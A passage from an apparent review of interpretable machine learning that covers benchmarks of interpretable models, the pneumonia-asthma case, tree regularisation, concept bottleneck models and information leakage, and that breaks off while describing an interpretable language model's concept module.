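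The EBM in this comparison also relied partly on TabPFN, a black box. Jia and colleagues first fitted TabPFN, identified the combinations of inputs that most affected its predictions, and added four of them to the EBM as extra terms. This is more cautious than using a black box to make predictions and then explaining them, because the final prediction still comes entirely from the EBM's readable terms.

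### Sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data but includes no black boxes, so it compares interpretable methods only with one another. It tests nine methods on 137 regression data sets and seven on 79 data sets with a yes-or-no outcome. Each method was limited to one processor core and five minutes for the final training run.

For regression, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, IGANN and polynomial regression came next, ahead of ordinary linear models and decision trees. Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical formula, IGANN is a GAM that fits its curves with small neural networks, and polynomial regression gives weights to powers and products of the inputs. The difference in raw scores between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant, so a one-line formula often did nearly as well as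 a full set of curves.

For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes was clearly worst. The other methods overlapped so much that the researchers could not rank them reliably. They also tried to use features of the data, such as the number of inputs, to predict which method would perform best. This worked reasonably well for regression but not for classification, where an analyst has to try several methods.

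Every method had a weakness:

| Method | What a person reads | Main weakness in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | Curves and at most two pair terms | Many inputs relative to the number of cases |
| Symbolic regression | One formula | Falls behind on large samples |
| IGANN | Curves | Slowest to train, apart from symbolic regression |
| Polynomial regression | Weights for powers and products | Many terms, and falls behind when the data shift |
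| Linear regression | One weight per input | Curved relationships |
| Decision tree | A series of questions | Straight-line relationships and shifts in the data |
| GOSDT | A smaller series of questions | Rare outcomes and long training |
| Nearest neighbours | The most similar past cases | Many inputs and few cases |
| Naive Bayes | Separate evidence from each input | Low accuracy on most data sets |

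The result for symbolic regression is surprising, since more data should help any method. The researchers let it run three times as long on ten of the largest data sets, but its accuracy hardly changed. It produced very short formulas however much data it had. The penalty for length was probably too strict, so the method missed finer patterns that a large sample would have supported. Lowering the penalty could fix this.

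GOSDT's trouble with rare outcomes may have a similar cause. The researchers allowed values of λ between 0.01 and 0.2. If only 5% of patients have a disease, a single-leaf tree that always predicts "healthy" has a 5% error rate. Even at the lowest λ, each extra leaf must reduce error by at least one percentage point, so the tree can have at most six leaves. With λ above 0.05, it can have only one leaf, so it misses every patient who has the disease.

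The researchers also tested how the methods cope with change by holding back a quarter of the range of outcomes from training. A model might learn from cheap and mid-priced houses, for example, and then have to predict the prices of expensive ones. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while polynomial regression and decision trees fell in the ranking. A regression tree normally predicts the average of the training cases in a leaf, so it cannot predict a price higher than any in its training data.

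Some models can be made easier to read with almost no loss of accuracy. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, did about as well as linear regression with all its weights. GOSDT produced much smaller decision trees than the ordinary greedy algorithm and was only slightly less accurate, but it took about 100 times as long to train. Richer models such as EBMs and polynomial regression also took ten to 100 times as long as simple ones. The researchers call this an "interpretability tax". A few extra minutes of training matter more to a company that retrains thousands of models every night than to a hospital that trains one a year.

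### Evidence for a trade-off

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, found that more interpretable models predicted less well. They predicted daily bicycle counts in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and temporary bike lanes. For each type of model, they generally fitted one version with few parameters, one with many, and one with tuned settings. They ranked all the models from easiest to hardest to interpret, first by type and then by number of parameters.

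Among the interpretable models, those that were harder to read tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among the black boxes the correlation was −0.05, so more complex black boxes did not clearly predict better. With tuned models only, the correlations were 0.38 for interpretable models and 0.2 for black boxes.

This is evidence that very simple models can be too simple, but it does not show that interpretable models predict less accurately than black boxes. Obster and colleagues report that interpretable boosted models with interactions often predicted better than the black boxes. Among the interpretable models, those with curves and interactions were more accurate than plain linear ones, as the comparisons of GAMs would suggest. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking of model types is partly a matter of opinion, and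 all the data concern bicycle traffic.

The loss is clearer when the inputs themselves are hard to read. In *Protein structural superfamily classification using hand-crafted and language model features*, Machingal, Busi and colleagues sorted sections of proteins into 45 families, using the same kind of simple linear classifier and changing only the inputs. Some inputs were hand-crafted measurements with a known biological meaning. Others were embeddings, which are lists of individually meaningless numbers produced by a neural network trained on protein sequences.

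Machingal and colleagues scored each classifier by averaging the share of a family's members it recognised and the share of other proteins it correctly rejected. A classifier that rejected everything would score 50%. The best embeddings scored between 90% and 99%, depending on the family, and beat the hand-crafted inputs by 8 to 21 percentage points. However, one new set of hand-crafted inputs, which describes how far apart touching parts of the protein are along its chain, reached about 88%. For two families, the researchers used these inputs to recover structural features that biologists already knew.

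A linear classifier explains nothing if its inputs are meaningless, even though most benchmarks would count it as interpretable. In this case, accuracy fell because readable inputs replaced learned ones, and better hand-crafted inputs recovered much of the loss. The usual tabular benchmarks cannot detect this kind of loss because their columns are already meaningful. Whether a problem counts as tabular can depend on how much work experts have put into describing it.

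### The pneumonia model

The best-known case for GAMs is the source of Lipton's asthma example. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues describe a 1990s US project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

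Another group on the project had trained a system that learns readable rules from the same data. It learned the false rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying, and doctors recognised that patients with asthma had died less often because they were treated more aggressively. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it might contain other dangerous patterns that no rule had exposed. They decided the network was too risky to use on patients and preferred logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

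About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with GAMs. They had data on about 14,000 patients and 46 inputs, and obtained these results:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| GAM with curves only | 0.854 |
| GAM with curves and pair terms | 0.858 |

The GAMs were slightly more accurate than the black boxes in the table. Logistic regression also did much better than it had in the 1990s, so part of the original gap may have come from how researchers prepared the data. The old network's 0.86 is therefore not directly comparable with the newer figures.

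The GAM had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time anyone could see the error in the model's asthma term. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may also have received faster care. A doctor can correct such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or raising it. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because related inputs, such as other lung conditions, could pick up part of the same pattern.

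None of this would show up in a benchmark. A model with the false lesson scores better on held-back patients from the hospitals that supplied the data, because the pattern holds there. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC slightly but make the model safer to use. A benchmark result showing that an interpretable model is half a point less accurate doesn't account for errors of this kind, which only someone who can read the model is likely to find and fix.

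### What the benchmarks count as interpretable

Most of these studies treat interpretability as a property of the model type, so they count every GAM as interpretable, whether it has five curves or fifty. With 30 inputs and up to 256 bins for each, an EBM's curves can contain 7,680 values, not counting pair terms. A person can still look at one curve at a time, but can't hold the whole model in mind. Räz (2023) credits GAMs with only "a certain degree of interpretability".

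The number of terms grows even faster in polynomial regression. With ten inputs, there are 285 possible terms made of up to three factors, and with 20 inputs there are 1,770. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* combined polynomial regression with lasso, which removes many of these terms, but the models still had far more than ordinary linear regression. A weight for one input squared times another is also harder to understand than a weight for a single input such as age. The method therefore gained part of its high accuracy by giving up the simplicity that makes linear regression attractive.

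Researchers also disagree on how to rank types of model by interpretability. Kruschel and colleagues rated decision trees low, which the 216-data-set study calls counter-intuitive. That study compares sizes only within a family, such as the number of nodes in two kinds of tree, on the grounds that there is no objective way to compare a tree with a formula or a set of past cases. Instead of ranking types, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas measure how many inputs a model uses, how many of them interact, and how many have effects that change direction, as when risk first falls and then rises with age. Their method then searches for models that balance these measures against accuracy in different ways.

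*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several algorithms for fitting GAMs and found that they do not always learn the same patterns from the same data. One algorithm's curve for age might show a sudden jump in risk where another's rises smoothly. Each curve describes its own model correctly, but a doctor who wants to learn about the disease can't tell from one model which curve to believe. This is a consequence of large Rashomon sets, which make accurate simple models easier to find but also allow those models to show different patterns.

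Krishnamoorthy's experiments show more clearly how much accuracy is lost by limiting a model's total size. His method caps the number of rules, inputs and pair terms that a person would have to inspect. It used about 14 to 28 times fewer components than the boosted trees and lost at most 1.4 points of AUC on average. The EBMs did slightly better than his method but used much larger lookup tables.

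## How can interpretability be built into the training of a neural network?

Designers working with hospital records, recorded speech or photographs often keep the neural network and change how they train it. Tree regularisation adds an interpretability penalty to the training objective. Concept bottleneck models constrain the network's structure so that every prediction passes through a layer of named concepts, and their training usually also penalises errors in predicting those concepts.

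### Tree regularisation

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, trained neural networks that a small decision tree could imitate. Designers already used penalties called L1 and L2, which keep a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) close to zero. A network with small weights can still be far too complicated to follow, so Wu and colleagues penalised the number of steps a person would need to work out an answer. Their training minimises

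prediction loss(*W*) + λ × Ω(*W*),

where *W* stands for all the network's weights and Ω (omega) is the average path length of a decision tree that imitates the network. They calculate Ω as follows:

1. Run the network on a set of training examples and round each output to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree to the network's answers, not to the true outcomes, and prune it.
3. Count the questions that each example passes through on its way to a leaf, and take the average.

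If half the patients reach a leaf after two questions and the other half after six, Ω is 4. Wu and colleagues chose path length over the total number of nodes because a tree that needs complicated branches for a few unusual patients can still be quick to use for everyone else.

Training a network requires knowing how a tiny change in each weight would change the objective. Ω can't be used directly in the objective because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the tree unchanged, and a slightly larger one can change it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate Ω from the main network's weights. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so it can replace Ω in the objective.

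The small network learns from pairs, each made up of a set of weights and the true path length for those weights. Each training step of the main network supplies only one pair, so the researchers added pairs from random weights and from fresh training runs. They also discarded old pairs as the main network moved away from its early weights. All this added little to the training time. A pass through the speech data took 2,191 seconds on average, compared with 2,116 for a similar network with an L2 penalty.

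In a toy problem, the network had to separate points above a parabola from points below it. Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the boundary into a line that fitted the curve badly. A strong tree penalty produced a boundary of horizontal and vertical segments, which separated the points better and which a tree can describe in a few questions.

The main experiments used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Wu and colleagues compared networks whose imitating trees had similar path lengths:

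| Prediction | Data | Average path length | AUC gain over L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of sepsis | 11,786 intensive-care patients | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Dangerously low immune-cell count | 53,236 patients with HIV | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Trouble taking HIV drugs as prescribed | The same patients | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Consonants such as "b" and "g" | Speech from 630 people | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 |

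Tree-regularised networks usually also beat ordinary decision trees of similar path length. These gains show that the tree penalty is a better way to get short paths than the alternatives, but they don't measure how much accuracy a network loses by having short paths. Some of the paths were also long. To predict whether a patient would need mechanical ventilation with an AUC of 0.88, the network needed an average path of 60 questions. The researchers cut this to 28 by using the network only to improve a simpler statistical model's prediction, but few doctors would work through that many questions at a bedside.

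A sepsis specialist found the tree for ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for some who had it. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the odd result led to hypotheses about variables missing from the records.

However, the network still makes the predictions, and the tree only imitates it. The two agreed on between 81% and 93% of test examples across the tasks. Agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital, where a doctor using the tree would get a different answer from the network's for about one patient in five. Rudin's objection to explanations that are right 90% of the time therefore applies here. Tree regularisation makes a network easier to explain, but it doesn't make the network interpretable by design. A hospital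 could use the tree by itself and read every step, but the accuracy figures above are for the networks.

A single small tree may also poorly imitate a network that treats different groups of patients differently. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) therefore introduced a version of the method that favors networks that a small tree can imitate within each of several contexts that people define beforehand. A hospital might, for example, want one tree for each ward.

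Tree regularisation also needs inputs that mean something, so Wu and colleagues left images to future work.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write a concept bottleneck model as

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

Here *x* is the image, *g* is a concept predictor that outputs one number per concept, and *f* is a label predictor that turns those numbers into the final prediction *ŷ*. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. A designer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept. The training images need labels for both the concepts and the final answer, but new images need no labels.

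Training uses a concept loss, which measures how far the predicted concepts are from the annotators' labels, and a task loss, which does the same for the final prediction. Koh and colleagues combine them in three ways:

- **Independent training** fits *g* to the annotated concepts and fits *f* separately, with the annotated concepts as its input. In use, *f* has to work with the imperfect concepts that *g* predicts.
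- **Sequential training** fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the outputs of *g*, so *f* can adapt to the mistakes that *g* tends to make.
- **Joint training** fits both at once by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. This lets *g* adjust its concept values in whatever way helps *f*.

Joint training produces an ordinary black box when λ is close to zero, because nothing ties the units to the concepts. It resembles sequential training when λ is very large.

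Koh and colleagues tested all three on about 36,000 knee X-rays with 10 concepts and on about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. The X-ray error in the table is the root-mean-square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The ordinary network has no concept layer, so the researchers trained a separate linear model to predict the concepts from its internal values.

| Training | X-ray error | Species wrong | Bird concepts wrong |
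|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Radiologists use these concepts to grade arthritis, so they contain most of the information the model needs. On the birds, the bottleneck added 2.4 percentage points of error with joint training and more than six with the other two methods.

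The bottleneck can also reduce errors when conditions change after training. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto that species' own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

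### Correcting a concept

If the model labels a flaw in the image as a bone spur, a user can correct that concept, and *f* then recalculates the prediction. Researchers call this a concept intervention. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

In this test, a program replaced the predicted concepts with the annotators' labels, and no radiologist took part. For the birds, the program corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and needed several such corrections to improve accuracy much. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they depend on the assumptions that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

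The way a model was trained affects how well corrections work. With every X-ray concept corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its label predictor had been trained on true concepts. Without corrections, it was slightly worse than the others. In a joint model with a very low λ, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. The model's concept values differed from the true ones, so its label predictor had not been trained on inputs like the corrected values.

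Corrections can also be hard to express as numbers. In the sequential and joint bird models, *f* receives each concept as an unbounded score rather than a probability. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the usual scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". When they gave *f* probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

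### When the list of concepts is incomplete

The bird results also depend on unusually convenient labels. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wing", Koh and colleagues gave that label to every photograph of a crow. Each species therefore has a fixed profile of 112 concepts, and a person could name the species from the full profile alone.

Few real lists of concepts are so complete. Annotation is expensive, and designers can't always foresee which concepts a task will need. Formally, a list is incomplete if

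*I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) > 0,

where *Y* is the label, *X* the image and *C* the true concepts. *I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula says that someone who already knows all the concepts could still learn something about the label by looking at the image. If a list of animal traits leaves out scales, for example, a model that relies on the list may struggle to recognise reptiles.

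Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the loss in performance by removing most of the concepts from two image datasets. Their hard bottleneck passes on each concept only as a yes or no. The last row shows how well a simple linear classifier performs when given the true concepts instead of predicted ones.

| Correct labels | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
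|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| True concepts, linear classifier | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With full lists, the hard bottleneck was about as accurate as the black box. With short lists, it was 17 points worse on birds and 24 points worse on animals. (The black box doesn't use concepts, yet its two results on birds differ by four points, so small differences in the table mean little.)

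The two losses seem to have different causes. Nine concepts are too few to tell 50 kinds of animal apart, and even with their true values the linear classifier was right only 76% of the time. The true values of the 22 bird concepts were enough for 85% accuracy, well above the black box, but the bottleneck did much worse because it had to predict the concepts from photographs. A longer list probably suffers less from wrong predictions because it contains overlapping concepts, such as the colours of neighbouring parts of the body, which make up for individual mistakes.

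### Side channels and concept embeddings

The simplest way to recover the lost accuracy is to add a side channel, a set of unnamed units that carry information from the image to the label predictor alongside the concepts. Researchers call such a model a hybrid. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that if a radiologist switches off "bone spur" in such a model, the unnamed units may still contain signs of a spur, so the prediction may not change as it should.

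Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, instead gave each concept more room. For every image and every concept, their network calculates two lists of numbers, called embeddings. One, *c*⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, *c*⁻, represents it as absent. The network also estimates the probability *p* that the concept is present, and it passes the mixture

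*p* × *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) × *c*⁻

to the label predictor. If *p* is 0.1 for "black wing", the mixture is nine parts "absent" to one part "present". A birdwatcher who can see that the wing is black sets *p* to 1, and the label predictor receives *c*⁺ alone. During training, the program makes such corrections at random, so the label predictor learns to respond to them.

Because the network calculates new embeddings for each image, the numbers for "black wing" can also describe the wing's shape or pattern. This extra information restores the accuracy. In tests by Marcou and colleagues, concept embeddings identified 64.8% of birds using 22 concepts, the same as the black box, and 91.9% of animals using nine, less than a percentage point below it. But a user sees only *p*, while the label predictor uses the whole mixture.

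### Two kinds of leakage

Leakage is information that a concept's representation carries beyond what the concept's name says. Let *Cᵢ* be the true value of a concept and *Ĉᵢ* the model's representation of it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds:

- **Task leakage:** *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Y*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Y*). The representation reveals more about the label than the true concept does.
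- **Inter-concept leakage:** *I*(*Ĉᵢ*; *Cⱼ*) > *I*(*Cᵢ*; *Cⱼ*). The representation reveals more about another concept than the true concept does. Birds with black wings often have black beaks, so the true concepts also reveal something about each other. Only the excess is leakage.

Leakage can occur through a single probability, even without embeddings or a side channel. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts describe features of the tumour, such as its grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers.

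To see how leakage could work here, suppose that treatment depends only on spread, that grade and spread are unrelated, and that the four combinations below are equally common. Suppose also that the biopsy image contains faint signs of spread. Training could then produce these values:

| True grade | Has it spread? | Right treatment | Model's probability of "high grade" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Whole body | 0.99 |
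| High | No | Local | 0.90 |
| Low | Yes | Whole body | 0.10 |
| Low | No | Local | 0.01 |

Rounding the model's four probabilities gives the correct grade every time. The true grade contains no information about the treatment (0 bits of mutual information), but the unrounded probabilities identify the treatment exactly (1 bit). A doctor would think the model had based its recommendation on the grade, when it had used their spread.

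A correction could also go wrong. A doctor who agrees that the second patient's tumour is high-grade might change 0.90 to 1 to confirm this. This label predictor associates values close to 1 with cancer that has spread, so its recommendation could change to whole-body treatment even though the doctor has added no information about spread.

### The case against leakage

Parisini and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. They compared two models of simple three-dimensional shapes whose concept and task accuracy were both perfect to three decimal places, so neither measure could distinguish them. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as the true concepts allow, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of that. The predicted concepts already rounded to the true values, so the replacement removed only the small differences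 between them, which the second model's label predictor had been relying on.

Across eight data sets, models with more task leakage lost more accuracy when the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true ones, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. Inter-concept leakage usually had a weaker effect. The main causes of leakage were incomplete lists of concepts, too little weight on the concept loss, concept representations that can carry more information than a yes or no, and a label predictor of the wrong form. Raising the weight on the concept loss, λ, reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10 the models often learned the task badly.

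Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but it doesn't stop the unit from containing more. In the worst case, the unit could encode the whole image. They add a penalty for any difference between a unit's value and the value expected from the concept label alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so training moves the unit's value towards +3 for every photograph of a black wing. These fixed targets also solve the problem of infinite scores, since a user who corrects the concept can enter +3 or −3.

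A hard bottleneck goes further and discards the decimals. This prevents leakage, but *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that it also makes predictions worse, and the results for short lists of concepts confirm this.

Even a model without leakage may have misleading concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports unfaithful concepts in a test that found no leakage, as well as leakage in a model whose concepts were faithful. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe an experiment in which models still output a value for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that showed it. For example, a model might infer a bird's hidden beak colour from its wings. The guess may often be right, but a user would mistake it for an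 observation.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when a model's list of concepts is incomplete, as most lists are, the model can't be accurate without task leakage. The label then depends on something in the image that the concepts don't cover, so that information has to reach the label predictor some other way. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes the middle position that well-controlled task leakage can be useful but inter-concept leakage is always undesirable.

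Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid model whose side channel carries the information *R*, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The side channel contains nearly everything that the image reveals about the label beyond the concepts.
- **Localisation:** *I*(*Y*; *Ĉᵢ* | *R*, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *Cᵢ* | *C*₋ᵢ), where *C*₋ᵢ means all the other concepts. What a concept adds to the prediction is in the part of the model that a correction changes, and the side channel doesn't duplicate it.

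To encourage benign leakage, the designer adds a term to the training objective, the task loss after a program has replaced every concept with its true value. The proof that this promotes sufficiency is short. After full correction, the label predictor receives *C* and *R*. The lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains, which is

*H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*),

where *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty left by the concepts alone. The data fix *H*(*Y* | *C*), so training can lower the loss only by making the side channel more informative. The proof assumes that the label predictor is flexible enough and that corrections change only the concepts.

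There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training tends to find simple solutions, and that using a corrected concept where it already is would be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. To test this, he trained a network with the new term but no concept loss. The units that the program had corrected during training came to match their concepts fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81.

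His main experiment used the bird photographs with 22 concepts. He compared an independent bottleneck, which has very little leakage, with a hybrid model that had 500 unnamed units and the new term in its objective. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent model. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid also did better as the program corrected more concepts.

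Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The leaky and independent models shared an average of 4.3 of the five. Two independent models from different training runs shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the new term shared 2.0 with the independent model. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way as the independent one, and asks why people should call only the independent model interpretable.

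Five large weights don't describe the hybrid's whole calculation, because it has 500 other, unnamed inputs, and many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. The two models' accuracies differ by 26 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs. Since they predict the concepts equally well and weight them similarly, most of that difference probably comes from the unnamed inputs. When the models disagree about a bird, a user could not tell from the concepts alone why the hybrid chose its answer.

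Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model explains its predictions only partly, but says the same is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. That seems wrong for a hard bottleneck, because its concepts fully determine the species it outputs, even though they may not be enough to determine the right one. A user can therefore trace every mistake. He also struggles to see why anyone would choose the less accurate model. A hospital that must justify each decision might have a reason, although 26 points would be a very large loss of accuracy.

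The good response to corrections is stronger evidence, since it shows that leakage doesn't always make corrections useless. But Parisini and colleagues warn that corrections are a poor test for leakage in concept embedding models, because models with more leakage can have better results after correction. Training these models includes corrections, so they may learn to respond well to them while their embeddings still carry hidden information. A model can therefore be easy to correct even when its explanations don't reflect how it makes predictions.

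### Correcting only some of the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term applies when a program has corrected every concept, but a birdwatcher or doctor would usually correct only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, tested the effect of correcting only some of the concepts.

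They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts *S* as

harm(*S*) = average loss after correcting *S* − average loss before any correction.

A positive value means that true information has made the predictions worse on average. Verghese and colleagues prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. The two conditions describe what information the model contains, but not how the label predictor's output changes when a correction alters only one part of that information.

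Suppose a model often mistakes black wings for brown ones in dim photographs, and its unnamed units record how dim the photograph is. The label predictor may have learned that brown wings in dim light usually mean a crow. If a birdwatcher corrects the wings to black, the input becomes black wings in dim light, a combination that was rare in training, and the predictor may no longer label the bird a crow.

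Verghese and colleagues looked for such harm in hybrid models of the bird photographs. They chose 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without the new term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the term, correcting them all lowered the loss by 0.0019, as Espinosa Zarlenga's argument would predict. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the loss rose above its starting value at some point.

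The harm is smaller than that percentage suggests, because a sequence counts as harmful even if the loss rises only slightly at a single point. The largest rise in a sequence averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the harm that full correction did without the new term. But these figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction could still seriously worsen the prediction for one bird while the average improved.

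The researchers then added another penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. To keep the calculation manageable, the program samples a few correction steps at random during training. The average largest rise in loss fell to 0.0004, and the share of harmful sequences fell to 51.4%. Making corrections safer barely reduced accuracy without corrections, which stayed at about 78% in all three versions. The concept predictions were slightly worse than in the model without either addition.

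These results limit the defence of leakage but don't refute it. Leaky models can be accurate and respond well to full correction, but the conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that a few true corrections will help. Verghese and colleagues tested only models with side channels, so their experiments don't show how much of the harm comes from leakage. Corrections might also do some harm in a hard bottleneck, since changing "black wing" but not a related concept can create an unfamiliar combination of concepts. The random order of the corrections also matters, because an expert would probably start with the concepts that seemed most important.

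Marcou and colleagues try to prevent unfamiliar combinations by letting a correction to a concept also change the side channel. Their model learns how the concepts and the side channel's unnamed units vary together. If black wings tend to go with a high value in one of these units, correcting the wings to black also raises that value. With 22 bird concepts, the model identified 68.2% of the birds without corrections and more than 90% once all the concepts were corrected.

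The model still needed Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term when the side channel was large. With 500 unnamed units, correcting concepts hardly changed its accuracy unless the term was included, in which case it responded to corrections about as well as it did with 20 units. Marcou and colleagues report average accuracy as the share of corrected concepts grows. That average can rise steadily even if some sequences of corrections make predictions worse along the way.

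## Can a large language model be built to be interpretable, and at what cost?

The concept bottlenecks for bird photographs used at most 112 concepts to choose among 200 species. A language model has to continue text on any subject, and it scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary for how well it would fit at a given position. A useful list of concepts would need many thousands of entries, and no team of experts could label enough text by hand.

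Two groups have trained language models to be easier to interpret. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters and a very long list of concepts built into it. Researchers at OpenAI removed most of the connections inside much smaller models so that people could trace the rest.

### Labelling the training text

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Guide Labs made its list of concepts. An existing language model tagged each short passage of 6.6 million documents with terms such as "gaming" or "lure-use", producing about 14 million different tags. A program then grouped tags with similar meanings, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and the language model named each group. The final list has 33,732 concepts. Most are topics, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine, and a few describe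 tone. A smaller model learned from these examples and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages. Each label marks a concept as present somewhere in a passage but doesn't identify the words that express it.

Language models can give a fluent name to a meaningless group, so Guide Labs tested the names with nine annotators. The annotators saw words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, but not the label itself. They wrote their own name for each list of words and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Across 100 concepts, they judged that the words did so in 55% of ratings, called them borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

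Eight annotators then rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the annotators did not approve every plausible name.

The study covers a tiny share of the list, and it compares names with words from the labelled text. It does not test whether the corresponding parts of Steerling-8B represent the concepts they are named after. To test that, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens that the concept promotes most strongly. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The same language model had tagged the original passages and named the concepts, so it might repeat its own mistakes when rating them.

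### How the concept module works

For each position in a text, a language model calculates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. Every token *y* in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, *W*ᵧ. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results to get the token's score, *h* · *W*ᵧ. Tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities.

Steerling-8B has a concept module just before this last step. The module rewrites the hidden state as a sum of three parts:

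*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε.

- **Known concepts** make up *k̂*, which is the sum of *kᵢ* × *Kᵢ* over the 33,732 concepts on the list. *Kᵢ* is a list of numbers that represents concept *i*, and *kᵢ* is a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the model detects it.
- **Discovered concepts** make up *û*, a sum of the same kind over 101,196 further concepts. They have no labels in the training data, and the model learns them by itself.
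- **The residual**, ε, is whatever the two sums leave out.

Since the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, it splits in the same way. The contribution of known concept *i* to the score of token *y* is exactly

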